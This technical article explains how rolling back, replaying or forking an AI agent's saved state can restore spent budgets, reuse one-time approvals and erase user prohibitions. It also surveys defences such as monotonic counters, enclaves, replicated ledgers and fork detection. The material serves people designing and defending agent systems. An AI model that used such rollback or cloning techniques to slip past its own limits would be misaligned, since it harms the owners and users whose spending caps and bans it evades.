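# Rollback and replay attacks on the persistent memory of AI agents

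## What it means to rewind, replay or fork an agent's memory

In an AI agent, a large language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or paying an invoice, and ordinary software carries them out. The model retains nothing between calls, so an agent that works for days depends on records outside the model. These records hold its notes and its limits, including how much it has spent, which approvals it has used up, and what its user has forbidden. In a rollback attack, someone replaces the records with an older copy. In a replay attack, someone presents an old message or approval a second time. Both attacks reuse genuine data, but they can cause the agent to overspend or do something its user has forbidden. A routine restore after a crash can have the same result.

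### What an agent keeps between sessions

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, argues that "memory" is too narrow a word for what such agents store. The wider term, "persistent state", covers everything an agent keeps between steps or sessions. This includes memories of past conversations, facts about the user, preferences and learned procedures, but also records of unfinished tasks, permissions, access tokens for other services, and triggers that start an action without a prompt.

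Some of an agent's stored memory can directly shape or authorize its actions. A stored preference can fill in the details of a tool call (a request from the model to outside software), and a saved access token can keep opening an account long after the user meant it to expire. If an agent starts from nothing on each task, its designer can judge it by the current prompt and tool calls. That check is not enough for an agent with persistent state, because the permission for today's action may come from something written to memory months earlier.

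Ding and colleagues separate facts, which the model weighs as evidence, from preferences, which the agent applies as standing instructions. The software often doesn't make this separation. A fact, a procedure and a log of past events may all be text entries that differ only in a tag. One plain text file can hold both a remark about code style and the rule for which outside company may see confidential code.

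### One day and one signed record

Suppose an agent may spend $100 a day. By 3 p.m. it has spent $80 and used approval A, which a manager granted for a single purchase. Its user has also told it not to contact a certain client. After every change, the system signs the agent's record of all this with a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute, so that any later tampering would show. Then somebody replaces the record with the copy from that morning.

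| | Record at 3 p.m. | Morning record, put back | The world outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent today | $80 | $0 | $80 has left the account |
| Approval A | Used | Unused | The purchase has gone through |
| The client | Do not contact | No instruction | The user still wants no contact |

The signature on the morning record is valid because the system did sign it. The agent compares the recorded $0 with its $100 limit and can spend another $100, which could bring the day's total to $180. Each return to the same record can add another $100. Approval A will pass a second time, and nothing in the record stops the agent from writing to the client.

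The signature protects the data's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered it since the system wrote it, but does not guarantee freshness, meaning that it is the latest version. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It’s a Feature, Not a Bug*, call such data "authentic yet stale". Encryption does not help, since an old encrypted file decrypts as well as a new one. A version number inside the record does not help either, because the morning record carries the morning's number and the two agree. From its saved state alone, the agent cannot tell whether it did nothing that day or somebody removed the day's history. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ElephantAgent*, a protocol for protecting agents' memory, give the general rule that a freshness reference in the saved state is rolled back with it, so the reference has to be stored elsewhere.

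Rollback means restoring an older but genuine version of stored state, whether through an attack, a fault or a deliberate choice. Replay means presenting a message or approval again after it has been used, or repeating an action that has already been carried out. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a *replay attack* as one in which an attacker captures login or access information and sends it again. *Memoir*, a 2011 paper by Parno, Lorch and colleagues on protecting the saved state of security-critical programs, distinguishes a replay, in which the recipient keeps its state but receives an old message, from a rollback, in which the recipient's state reverts.

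A rollback can also make a replay succeed. The usual defence against replay is for the recipient to keep a list of what it has already accepted, and a rollback removes the latest entries from that list. If someone presents approval A again at three o'clock, the agent can refuse it because its record marks the approval as used. After the rollback, the record no longer has that mark, so the agent accepts the approval again.

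A fork happens when two or more histories continue separately from the same saved state. If two copies of the agent start from the three o'clock record, each correctly calculates that $20 remains. If both spend it, the day's total reaches $120. Neither copy began from an old record, so a freshness check that runs only at start-up would pass both. In *ROTE*, a study of programs on Intel's secure processors, Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues count both feeding a program old data and starting several instances of it as ways to carry out a rollback attack. Forking is also a normal feature of agent software. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) note that E2B, a cloud service that runs agents in isolated machines, lets a developer start any number of machines from one snapshot. The manual for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, recommends a fork to users who want to try a different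 approach and keep the original session.

### Records that may only move forward

State continuity is the property that a program's saved state only moves forward, even across crashes and restarts. Parno and colleagues split it into two requirements. An adversary must not be able to force the program into an invalid state, or into a valid state by an invalid step, and a crash must not leave the program stuck. In the spending example, a total of $0 is valid, since every day starts with it, but going from $80 to $0 in the middle of an afternoon is an invalid step.

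Spending totals, used approvals, revocations and prohibitions each record an event that reduces what the agent may do from then on. If a rollback removes the record, the agent regains the permission. Parno and colleagues give the example of a program that checks passwords. Rolling it back can undo a user's password change, so the old password works again. Rolling back its count of wrong guesses lets an attacker keep guessing without triggering the delay. That count enforces a rate limit, just as the agent's spending total enforces its limit of $100 a day.

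An example from Jin and colleagues shows that a rollback need only change a little text. An organisation keeps a memory file that tells its agent which service may review its code. An early version approves an outside vendor. A later version revokes that approval for confidential data and requires embargoed code to go only to an internal reviewer. If the early version is restored, everything in the file was once true, but the agent resumes under an authorisation that the organisation has withdrawn.

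Ding and colleagues call the requirement "authority monotonicity", meaning that authority may narrow over time but must never silently broaden again. Authority can still broaden through new events that the system can record and that someone is entitled to make. For example, the spending total returns to $0 at midnight under the owner's own rule, and the user can lift the ban on the client next week. A rollback produces the same permissions without any such event.

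If a restore wipes out ordinary notes, such as a meeting summary or a half-finished plan, the agent only has to redo some work, and often the user wanted the notes removed. Anthropic lists undoing changes that introduced bugs among the common uses of its rewind feature. A system that refused every return to an earlier state would prevent such repairs. Burke and colleagues criticise earlier defences for treating all rollback as malicious, which prevents recovery from corruption or a bad configuration.

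The boundary between notes and permissions is not always clear. Wu and colleagues describe a coding agent that removes malware from a project, scans the result and notes that the scan passed. If a restore brings back the infected files but keeps the note, the agent may release the project as verified. The note only records a fact, but the agent uses it as permission to release. A piece of state matters if a later action depends on it, and its label is a poor guide to whether one does.

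### Who or what puts the old record back

The most powerful adversary is the host, meaning whoever controls the machine the agent runs on, such as a dishonest cloud operator or an intruder. Parno and colleagues assume an adversary that can change or delete anything on the disk, retrieve old versions of it, and cut the power at any moment, but cannot forge signatures or look inside the protected program. Jin and colleagues assume much the same for agents. Rollback is easy for such an adversary because it requires only an old copy of a file that the host stored.

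An insider can rewind an agent without breaking into anything, because agent software commonly has a rewind button. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers an employee who uses it to return an agent to a moment just after it received an approval. The log in Google's agent toolkit keeps the requests that a rewind cancels, so an auditor can find them later. But those requests don't affect the agent's next action, because the system leaves them out of what it next sends to the model, which, in the manual's words, "effectively forgets" them.

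Zheng and colleagues also consider an outsider with no access to the machine, the records or the button. If the agent calls a service that the outsider controls, the outsider can use it to crash the agent after an irreversible action such as a payment. The software framework that runs the agent then automatically restores an earlier state.

The failures that Wu and colleagues describe can also happen without an adversary. They don't require a corrupted checkpoint (a saved copy of some of an agent's state, from which a system can later restore it) or a compromised recovery mechanism. A power cut can cause them, and so can an administrator who restores last night's backup for good reasons. Either would leave the owner of the agent in the example $80 over the limit, just as an attack would.

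These cases call for different defences. A spending total kept in an ordinary database, separate from the agent's checkpoints, survives if the agent crashes or someone rewinds it. But a host that controls the database's disk can rewind the total too, so defending against the host requires keeping the record on hardware or other machines that the host cannot rewind.

Rewinding, replaying and forking all differ from memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets false or harmful content into an agent's memory. Microsoft's account of how it protects memory in its Microsoft 365 assistant gives a hypothetical case in which hidden instructions in a shared document lead the assistant, days later, to store content the attacker chose. This kind of poisoning adds text from an untrusted source, which a defender can look for, and Microsoft runs classifiers that check content for malicious input before the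 assistant stores it. A rollback adds no text, and every sentence in the old record came from the right person and was correct at the time, so Jin and colleagues conclude that no inspection of content will flag it. Conversely, poisoned memory that entered by the normal route passes any freshness check because it is the latest version. Restoring a clean copy is an obvious remedy for poisoning, which is one more reason that a blanket ban on rollback would be a mistake.

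### What a restore cannot take back

In the spending example, the record went back to $0, but the $80 was still spent. Engineers have long known about this problem in distributed systems, where programs on several machines work together by exchanging messages. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, explains how such systems recover. Each program saves checkpoints from time to time and restarts from one of them after a failure. If a program goes back to a point before it sent a message, the receiver must go back to a point before the message arrived. Otherwise the system would be in a state where a message had been received but never sent, which no correct run could produce.

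Rollback works as long as everyone involved can go back, which the outside world cannot do. A printer cannot take back a character, and a cash machine cannot recover the notes it has paid out. So before the system sends any output to the outside world, it must make sure it can recover the state that produced that output, whatever fails afterwards. This is the output commit problem. Before the agent sends the payment, it must record "$80 spent" where no later restore can erase it.

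A system can meet the requirement by taking a checkpoint before every output, but this adds a lot of overhead. Or it can log each unpredictable event, such as an incoming message, and after a crash rerun the program with the same events in the same order to restore its state. Elnozahy and colleagues explain that the second method assumes the program will always produce the same output from the same starting state and events. An agent that calls its model again after a restore breaks this assumption. Zheng and colleagues point out that the model may write a slightly different request the second time, even with its randomness setting at zero, and that the bank or shop receiving it will treat it as a new request.

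The recovery boundary separates what a checkpoint restores from what it leaves unchanged. It differs between products and is not always where a user would expect. Google's rewind restores the state of one session but not the state that belongs to the user or to the whole application. Claude Code's rewind does not restore files that the agent changed through a shell command. A wider boundary restores more, but Wu and colleagues stress that even a checkpoint of everything inside the agent system does not restore payment services, mailboxes or remote databases. Ding and colleagues observe that changes to such external systems often cannot be literally undone, only compensated for by a further action, such as a refund.

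The agent in the spending example overspends because this boundary includes its spending total but not the money, so a restore reverts the total without undoing the payments. The remedy is to keep the total in a ledger, a durable record of used approvals and budgets that is stored outside the agent's restorable memory. After a restore, the agent would then read $80 from the ledger, whatever its own memory contained.

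### Nonces, timestamps, idempotency keys and counters

A nonce is a value that a protocol uses only once. According to NIST's *nonce* entry, its usual purpose is to show that data is live and not a replay. One party sends a random number with a question, and the other party has to include that number in a protected answer. An old answer cannot contain it. The agent protocol of Jin and colleagues sends a new nonce each time it asks its ledger for the latest state. The nonce proves that the ledger's answer is new, but if somebody had rolled back the ledger itself, that new answer would contain an old state.

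A timestamp lets the recipient reject a message more than, say, five minutes old. This needs a clock the attacker cannot set, and a replay within the five minutes still gets through. Timestamps are weaker as a test of whether saved state is current, because an old record may well be the latest one if nothing has happened since.

Idempotency keys deal with repeated requests. An operation is idempotent if repeating the identical request has the same effect as making it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but paying $80 is not. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft internet standard, covers the case where a request times out and the client cannot tell whether the server acted on it. The client attaches a unique key to the request and sends the same key when it tries again. The server recognises the key and responds as it would for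 the completed request, without acting twice. If the same key arrives with different contents, the server should return an error. The method works only while both sides keep the key. The draft allows servers to delete keys after a published period, and if a client loses its key in a restore and makes a new one, the server will treat the retry as a new request.

A monotonic counter is a protected number that can go up but never down. Each time a program saves its state, it raises the counter and writes the new value into the saved record. When it restarts, it compares the value in the record with the counter. If an older record carries the number 4 and the counter is at 7, the program rejects the record, even if its signature is valid. The counter has to be kept where restoring old data can't reset it, for example in a security chip. Parno and colleagues set out to solve a problem that the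 counter introduces. If the machine crashes after raising the counter but before saving the new record, no record on the disk will ever match the counter again, and the program will lock out its rightful owner.

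## Counters that protect saved state in secure processors

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that shields running code and data from whoever operates the machine. Intel released its version, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), in 2015. A developer puts the sensitive part of a program into an enclave, a region of memory that the operating system cannot read or alter. The processor can prove to a remote customer which code the enclave is running. An owner could keep an agent's spending record in an enclave on a rented machine, and the cloud operator could not read or edit it. This protection lasts only while the enclave is running.

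### Why an enclave cannot recognise its newest file

An enclave has no disk of its own. To keep its state across a reboot, it has to hand that state to the operating system, which the attacker may control. SGX protects the state through sealing, in which the enclave encrypts and authenticates its data with a key that depends on the chip and the enclave's code. The same code on the same chip gets the same key after every restart, so the enclave can open its latest saved state, but also any older version.

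Matetic and colleagues trace the problem to the processor, which keeps no lasting state between runs of an enclave. The enclave's only record of its past is whichever saved file the operating system supplies. If that file is old, an enclave that enforces a budget can overspend, as the agent did with its morning record.

### The counter protocol

The basic defence uses a monotonic counter that the host cannot reset. Suppose the enclave is about to save version 7 of its state.

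1. The enclave computes a hash of the new state, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the state changes.
2. It raises the counter from 6 to 7 and joins the number 7 to the hash.
3. It signs the hash and the number together with its secret key.
4. It gives the state, the number and the signature to the operating system, which writes them to disk.
5. On restart, the enclave recomputes the hash of whatever file it receives and checks the signature. It then reads the counter and continues only if the counter matches the number in the file.

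The signature must cover the hash and the number together, or the host could attach the number 7 to the state from version 4. In SGX, sealing replaces the signature. The counter reading also needs protection, for example with a nonce.

### A crash between version 7 and version 8

Each save writes to both the disk and the counter, and the machine can lose power between the two writes. Suppose the disk holds version 7 and the counter is at 7 when the enclave records a payment, which produces version 8. If the disk is written first, a crash between the writes leaves version 8 on the disk and the counter at 7. If the counter is written first, the crash leaves version 7 on the disk and the counter at 8.

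| | Counter raised first | State written first |
|---|---|---|
| Newest file on disk | Version 7 | Version 8 |
| Counter | 8 | 7 |
| On restart | No file matches | Version 7 matches |
| Danger | The owner is locked out | Two different files can both carry the number 8 |

If the enclave raises the counter first and then crashes before saving version 8, it restarts with version 7 and a counter that is one step ahead. It would find the same file and counter if it had saved version 8 and the host were hiding that file, so it cannot tell a crash from an attack. If it accepted version 7 anyway, a host that controls the power could undo the latest step at will. If it refused, the agent would stay within its $100 limit but could never run again, which is the lockout that Parno and colleagues set out to prevent.

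Writing the state first avoids the lockout, since version 7 still matches the counter. But the unused version 8 file stays on the disk. The enclave resumes from version 7, receives a different request and writes a second file numbered 8. When the counter reaches 8, both files match it. Niu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Narrator*, a system for protecting enclaves in the cloud, identify the underlying weakness, which is that a counter value is not tied to one particular state. In a program that limits password guesses, each file numbered 8 could record a different guess, so the host gets several guesses while the counter increases only once.

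### Memoir and Ariadne

Memoir, the 2011 system by Parno and colleagues, predates SGX and uses the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers. Instead of a count, it keeps a summary of every request the program has handled. The summary starts at zero, and each new request r is hashed into it:

H(n) = Hash(H(n−1) ‖ r(n)), where ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end.

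The chip's protected memory holds only the latest 20-byte summary. Before the program runs, ordinary software writes the eighth request to disk next to version 7. The program checks version 7, replaces H(7) with H(8) in the chip, and only then carries out the request. If the power fails at this point, the disk still has version 7 and the eighth request. On restart, the program hashes the two together, finds that the result equals H(8), and runs the request again. The program would reject a different request because its hash would not match, so the host can make the program repeat its last step but cannot change it.

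Like other recovery methods that rerun logged events, this works only if the program is deterministic, meaning that a rerun always gives the same result. To ensure this, Parno and colleagues treat the time as part of the request and generate random numbers from a stored seed. A module that only adds up an agent's payments would easily be deterministic, but one that calls a language model would have to save the model's reply and treat it as an input. Repeating a request can also send its output a second time, because the program cannot detect whether the first copy left the machine. If the output is a payment order, both copies will be identical, including any idempotency key, so a bank that honours such keys will pay only once.

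Memoir's protection depends on the chip, the program itself and the small layer of code that isolates the program. In tests, rollback protection added 76 milliseconds to each request, 43 for writing the request to disk and 33 for writing to the chip. The chip's memory was a tighter limit than this delay, because manufacturers expected it to survive only about 100,000 writes. At one write a second, it would wear out in less than 28 hours.

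Parno and colleagues therefore designed a variant that writes to this memory only twice per boot. It keeps the running summary in a chip register that any reboot clears, and copies it to lasting memory at shutdown. This requires a backup power supply to allow time for the copy. If the power fails without warning, the program finds the register empty and will not run, so the lockout returns. The team did not build the firmware hook that would trigger the copy in a power failure. They wrote machine-checked safety proofs for both designs, with 74 named theorems, which assume that the chip and the isolation layer work as specified.

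*Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) writes the state first and then raises the counter. It also reduces wear on the chip's memory by counting in a balanced Gray code, in which each update flips only one bit and the flips are spread evenly over the bits. In ordinary binary, going from 7 to 8 changes 0111 to 1000, which flips four bits.

Ariadne is still slow because it has to wait for the TPM chip. Niu and colleagues cite the Ariadne paper's figures of about 97 milliseconds to increment a TPM counter and 35 milliseconds to read one, which allows roughly ten updates a second. In their comparison, Ariadne prevents rollback and recovers from crashes but does not prevent forks. They note that a program can use a separate TPM register to detect that another copy has already started.

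### Counters that wear out

Intel supplied a counter service with SGX, but it was too slow and wore out too quickly for frequent use. *Trust Management as a Service* (Gregor, Ozga and colleagues, 2020) reports a maximum of 20 increments a second. Matetic and colleagues measured 80 to 250 milliseconds per increment, depending on the model, or 4 to 12 increments a second. The counter's memory became unusable after 1.05 million writes. An enclave that saved its state every 250 milliseconds would reach that limit in about three days, or in two years if it saved once a minute.

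A delay of a quarter of a second would hardly affect an agent that makes a few payments a minute. Wear on the memory that stores the counters would matter more, as would how easily the counters can be lost. Matetic and colleagues found that reinstalling Intel's supporting software, or removing the battery that preserves the machine's firmware settings, deleted every counter. According to Niu and colleagues, the latest version of SGX no longer supports monotonic counters.

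PALÆMON, built by Gregor and colleagues, uses the counter much less often. It stores secrets for other programs, along with the latest fingerprint of each program's files. One of its first users was a company that sold machine-learning software and wanted to limit how many models each customer could produce with it. Without rollback protection, a customer could exceed the limit by restoring an earlier copy of the files, just as an agent could exceed its daily budget.

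PALÆMON raises the hardware counter once per start instead of once per update. Suppose its database and the counter are both at 7. The service checks that they match, raises the counter to 8, and begins to accept requests. While it runs, the database stays at 7, so any copy made during that time will fail the check later. A clean shutdown writes 8 into the database as its last step, so the service can start again. Because updates don't wait for the slow counter, Gregor and colleagues report a throughput five orders of magnitude above that of SGX's own counters.

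After a crash, the database still holds 7 while the counter reads 8, so PALÆMON will not restart. Gregor and colleagues say they treat a crash as an attack. They justify this by assuming well-maintained machines with backup power and a second instance of the service that can take over. For the programs it manages, PALÆMON also has an optional strict mode, which blocks a restart after an unclean exit until a board of stakeholders approves it. The board can consider evidence the software lacks, such as whether the building lost power.

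Another system, ADAM-CS, accepts a small amount of rollback in return for speed. Niu and colleagues describe it as a set of TPM counters on several machines that together support thousands of increments a second. Updates from about the last 10 milliseconds before a crash can still be rolled back. That may be tolerable for a log of page visits, but if the lost update recorded that an approval had been used, the approval could become valid again.

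### Helpers on other machines

ROTE (Matetic et al., 2017) stores each enclave's counter in the memory of helper enclaves on other machines instead of in counter hardware. When an enclave updates its state, a service on its machine increments the counter and sends the new value to the helpers. They record the value and send it back, and a second round of messages confirms it. After a restart, the service retrieves the helpers' stored values and uses the highest.

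If an attacker may have broken the processors of f helpers, and u helpers may be unreachable at any one time, the group needs n = f + 2u + 1 members. With f = 1 and u = 1, the group has four members, and the service waits for three answers because one member may be unreachable. Any two sets of three out of four share at least two members, and at most one of these is broken. So at least one honest helper that recorded the latest update will answer after a restart.

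A ROTE update took only 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network. ROTE has to trust the administrator who sets up the group. Matetic and colleagues concluded that an attacker could violate integrity only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. Niu and colleagues later found a flaw in the restart procedure that let an attacker create two parallel groups, each with its own counters. In their fix, a helper checks that it can still reach enough of the group before accepting a restarted machine.

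ROTE also does not solve the crash problem. It increments the counter before the enclave saves its state, so a crash between the two steps can still lock the enclave out, no matter how many machines hold the counter.

Narrator, by Niu and colleagues, combines ROTE's helpers with Memoir's approach to crashes. The enclave saves its current state and the new request to disk, then sends a hash of both to a group of 2f + 1 helper enclaves, of which up to f may be down. It carries out the request and releases the result only after f + 1 helpers have recorded the hash. After a crash, the enclave retrieves the hash from the helpers, checks the saved file against it and runs the request again. As with Memoir, the program has to be deterministic.

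Narrator replaces ROTE's trusted administrator with a blockchain, a public record that many parties maintain together. Each helper registers its machine there once, so nobody can later set up a second group on the same machines. Recording every update on the blockchain would remove the need for helpers, but Niu and colleagues reject this as too slow and expensive. A Bitcoin transaction could take up to an hour to confirm and cost $1.60 on average. Their prototype omits the blockchain step, so their measurements cover only the helpers.

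With five helpers, Narrator processed 5,880 updates a second, compared with 231 for ROTE and 81 for a TPM counter on the same machines. Most of that gain comes from batching, in which a helper handles up to 60 updates from different programs as one. Without batching, Narrator processed 231 updates a second, the same as ROTE, and Niu and colleagues acknowledge that ROTE could use batching too. The test ran the five helpers on four desktop computers, so two shared a machine, and the network delay was simulated. A single agent would gain little from batching because it has few updates to combine. The wait for each update, which was between 3 and 8 milliseconds on a local network, would matter more to it.

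Relying on helpers can make protected state unavailable. With five helpers, f is 2, so if three are down, no program can read or update its protected state. No rollback can happen during that time, because nothing can proceed. A hostile operator could cause such a stoppage, and none of these designs can stop an operator from switching the machines off. Niu and colleagues do not count a deliberate stoppage as an attack on their system, since customers would easily notice it.

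A helper that restarts also needs replies from f + 1 working helpers before it can rejoin. If a power cut takes down three of the five, the remaining two are too few to readmit them, so the group cannot recover by its normal procedure. Niu and colleagues recommend placing the helpers in one data centre for speed. With a 20-millisecond delay between machines, updates took 44 to 51 milliseconds. But helpers in the same data centre are more likely to lose power together.

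More recent systems offer this protection as a general service. *Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, describes a cloud service that keeps an append-only ledger, where programs can add entries but not remove them. A program in a TEE can consult the ledger to check whether the data it has received is the latest. Only a small program, which also runs in a TEE, has to be trusted, and the rest of the service relies on ordinary fault-tolerant storage.

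*Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) is designed for newer TEEs that shield a whole virtual machine, so that customers can run existing software in them unchanged. It intercepts each write to the disk and copies it to backup machines, from which it restores lost data after a crash. It slowed databases and file systems by at most 19 percent, except in one test that constantly forced data to disk. Rollbaccine could in principle protect an agent framework that stores its checkpoints in an ordinary database, without any change to the framework's code.

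### Proofs and their assumptions

The flaw in ROTE's restart procedure shows how easily experts can miss errors in these protocols. Jangid, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Formal Verification of State Continuity for Enclave Programs*, looked for such errors with Tamarin, a tool engineers normally use to check communication protocols. The user describes a system as a set of rules and states a property that should always hold. Tamarin then searches for a sequence of events that breaks the property, or proves that none exists. Jangid and colleagues realised that an enclave's host has much the same powers as an attacker on a network. The host cannot see inside the enclave, but it can block, reorder and repeat everything that goes in or out.

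Jangid and colleagues modelled the core of three open-source SGX applications and found a flaw in each. One flaw involved monotonic counters and another involved sealed files. The third involved variables in the enclave's own memory, which two threads (parts of the program running at the same time) could change in an order the host controlled. State continuity can therefore fail even if no one touches a saved file. The researchers confirmed that an attacker could exploit the flaws, and used the Tamarin prover to prove that corrected versions of the models were free of them.

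These proofs apply to hand-written models, not to the programs themselves. Tamarin assumes perfect cryptography and cannot measure elapsed time. It also treats all operations in one rule as a single step. If a modeller put "raise the counter" and "save the file" in the same rule, the model would not allow a crash between them, so it would leave out the problem with version 7, which the program would still have.

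Other theoretical work examines how many machines a system needs if some of them may restart with old data. Designers of replicated systems, which keep copies of the same data on several machines, usually assume either that a faulty machine stops or that it may do anything, including send false information. Tolerating the second kind of fault, called Byzantine, takes more machines and more messages. Dinis, Druschel and Rodrigues argue that neither assumption fits a machine with a TEE, which follows its program correctly while it runs but may come back from a restart with an old state.

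Two standard replication protocols adapted to the restart-rollback model had 1.25 to 55 times the throughput of versions that tolerate Byzantine faults, and matched the speed of versions that tolerate only crashes. The model no longer applies if an attacker breaks into the secure processor and makes it send false messages.

Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025), in *TEE Is Not a Healer*, worked out the exact number of machines needed to store a value that many clients can read and overwrite. Let k be the number of machines that may fail in any way, which includes stopping for good, crashing endlessly or rolling back. Let r be the number of these that may roll back, and b the number of healthy machines that may restart at least once and return with their data intact. Reliable storage is possible if and only if the total number of machines n satisfies

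n ≥ 2k + min(b, r) + 1.

Three machines are enough to tolerate one failure if nothing ever rolls back. If the failed machine may roll back and one healthy machine may restart, four are needed, because a healthy restart and a rollback look the same from outside. This is the same number needed to tolerate one machine that can send false messages. If healthy machines never restart, three are enough even if the failed machine rolls back, because the system can ignore the saved state of any machine that restarts.

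This formula assumes fixed limits on failures over the whole life of the system, and such limits are hard to guarantee for a service that runs for years. Keshavarzi and colleagues therefore also designed TEE-Rex, an algorithm that tolerates rollbacks on any number of machines over time. It needs neither trusted counters nor durable storage, because a machine that restarts rebuilds its data from the others. It is unsafe for the machine to simply ask a large enough group of the others and copy the newest answer, though this is the obvious method. The three researchers also found safety errors in some earlier published recovery designs.

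TEE-Rex never returns a stale value, but it can stop responding. It keeps working only if enough machines eventually stop crashing. In addition, either restarts must not be too frequent or enough machines must never crash. A power cut that restarted every machine at once would violate these conditions, because no machine would still have the data in memory.

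## Two running copies from one saved state

Counters let a program reject an old record, but a host can also fork the program by starting two copies from the newest one.

### Restarting a program and cloning it

*The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) describes two routes to a fork. In its notation, f(s, i) is the state a program reaches when it handles input i in state s. If an honest host passes on inputs i1 and i2 in turn, the program goes from its starting state s0 to s1 = f(s0, i1), and then to s2 = f(s1, i2).

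Suppose the program enforces a limit of $100, i1 is a request to pay $70 and i2 is a request to pay $60. In state s1 the program has $30 left, so it refuses the $60. A dishonest host can get both payments through in either of these ways:

- **Restarting.** The host lets the program pay the $70 and save s1, then stops it and restarts it from s0. The program handles the $60 request in a state where the $70 payment never happened, and reaches f(s0, i2).
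- **Cloning.** The host starts a second copy from s0 while the first is still running. One copy receives i1 and reaches f(s0, i1), and the other receives i2 and reaches f(s0, i2).

Either way, $130 leaves the account, but only restarting requires the host to supply an outdated record.

The processor identifies an enclave by a hash of its code and some details of the machine, so two copies on one machine have the same identity. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* that a host cannot duplicate the memory of a running enclave. But it can start as many enclaves from the same code as the machine has room for, and all of them can open the same sealed files. If a customer verifies one enclave and gives it a secret, and the enclave seals that secret to disk, every clone can read it.

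### How copies multiply a limit

If an agent has a limit L and has already spent s, then n copies that each keep their own count can bring the total to

s + n(L − s).

Each copy stops at $100 by its own count, so three copies started from a fresh daily record can spend $300, and ten can spend $1,000. If three copies start from the three o'clock record, with $80 already spent, they can bring the total to $140. An auditor who looked at any one record would find a correct sum and a valid signature. Somebody would detect the overspending only by comparing the records or adding up the payments at the bank.

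Prohibitions and one-time approvals fail in the same way. Each copy marks a one-time approval as used after using it once, so three copies use it three times. If the user tells one copy not to contact a client, the others never receive the instruction.

Briongos and colleagues assessed 72 published SGX applications and found 14 open to cloning. Three of the 14 used monotonic counters and were safe from rollback. Another seven saved no state, so a host had nothing to roll back but could still run several copies. Databases were the most vulnerable group, with nine of the 14 databases assessed open to cloning. A host can send some users of a database to one copy and some to another, so that changes made by one group never reach the other. The researchers worked largely from design documents, and they counted an application as vulnerable only if cloning let an attacker do more than stop the service.

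A counter can expose clones if the program checks it at the right moment. Wilde and colleagues describe Proof of Luck, a protocol in which enclaves draw random numbers to decide who adds the next block to a blockchain. Each enclave raises the machine's counter before the draw and checks it again before releasing the result. If several copies are running, each one raises the counter, and all but one find a value they did not expect. An agent could raise and check a counter in the same way for each payment.

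Briongos and colleagues had earlier built CloneBuster, a clone detector that needs no counter. An enclave fills a chosen part of the processor's cache (a small, fast memory) with its own data and times how long it takes to read it back. A clone uses the same part of the cache and pushes the data out, which slows the reads. CloneBuster scored up to 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed clones and false alarms, even with a demanding program running beside it.

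### Comparing histories

Users of a service can also detect a fork by comparing what it has shown them, an idea that comes from research on file storage. *Building secure file systems out of Byzantine storage* (Mazieres and Shasha, 2002) defined a property called fork consistency. *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (Li, Krohn and colleagues, 2004) presented a file system that has this property and lets people share files on a server they do not trust.

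Li and colleagues explain the principle with a simplified version of their system. The server keeps a list of every operation. When a user reads or changes a file, the user's software signs the new operation together with the entire history before it. It also checks that the user's own previous operation is still in the list.

The server cannot forge signatures, but it can hide Alice's latest change from Bob. If it does, Bob signs a history that lacks her change, and Alice's history lacks his new operation. If the server later showed Bob anything new from Alice, her signature would cover a history without his last operation, and his software would reject it. Fork consistency means that a server can split its users' views but cannot rejoin them unnoticed. The working version of SUNDR replaces the full history with signed summaries and version numbers, because sending every past operation to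 every user would take too much bandwidth.

Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues (2017), in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, applied the idea to enclaves. In Lightweight Collective Memory (LCM), a group of clients who trust one another share a program in an enclave. Each request works as follows:

1. The client sends its request with the sequence number and hash from the last reply it received.
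2. The enclave compares them with the last number and hash it recorded for that client, and halts if they differ.
3. The enclave carries out operation o, gives it the next sequence number t, and extends its hash to Hash(h ‖ o ‖ t ‖ i), where h is the previous hash and i identifies the client.
4. The enclave saves its state and returns the result with the new number and hash. It also reports the latest operation that a majority of clients are known to have observed, which LCM calls stable.

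The hash summarises the program's whole history, much as Memoir's does, but LCM stores it with the clients instead of in a security chip. LCM therefore avoids slow counters that wear out, and the owner can move the program to another machine. A data store protected by LCM ran at 72 to 98 percent of the speed of the same store in an enclave without LCM.

LCM also distinguishes a crash from a rollback in a case where a counter cannot. A client that receives no reply resends its request, marked as a retry. If the enclave crashed before saving its state, it carries out the request. If it crashed afterwards, it sends the stored result.

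Suppose a host starts two copies of an LCM program that five clients are using. If one copy processes a client's payment and the host sends that client's next request to the other copy, the numbers will not match and the second copy will halt. The host can avoid this by always sending the same three clients' requests to one copy and the remaining two clients' requests to the other. The two clients will then notice that their operations no longer become stable, because stability requires a majority, which is three of the five. The other three will notice nothing unless they wait for confirmation from all five clients.

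At most one copy can have a majority of clients, so an agent could hold each payment until the request for it is stable. This would keep both copies from spending the budget, but every payment would have to wait for other clients to make contact. Brandenburger and colleagues suggest that clients send empty requests at intervals to speed this up.

### When the clients never communicate

If the host keeps two clients apart and they have no other contact, each sees a history that looks complete and consistent. An operation that fails to become stable only hints at a split, since the other clients may be idle. In an example from Li and colleagues, Alice changes a file and goes offline, and the server discards the change before Bob arrives. If Bob does not know that Alice was there, he cannot detect the loss. Li and colleagues show that no system can do better without a trusted party online. If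 Alice and Bob ever compare what they have seen, even by telephone, they can discover the split.

Li and colleagues propose a "time stamp box", a trusted machine that does nothing but update a single file every five seconds. Users who see its latest update know that any split between them began within the past five seconds. An agent could be built to stop spending when the updates stop, which would limit the damage to a few seconds of payments.

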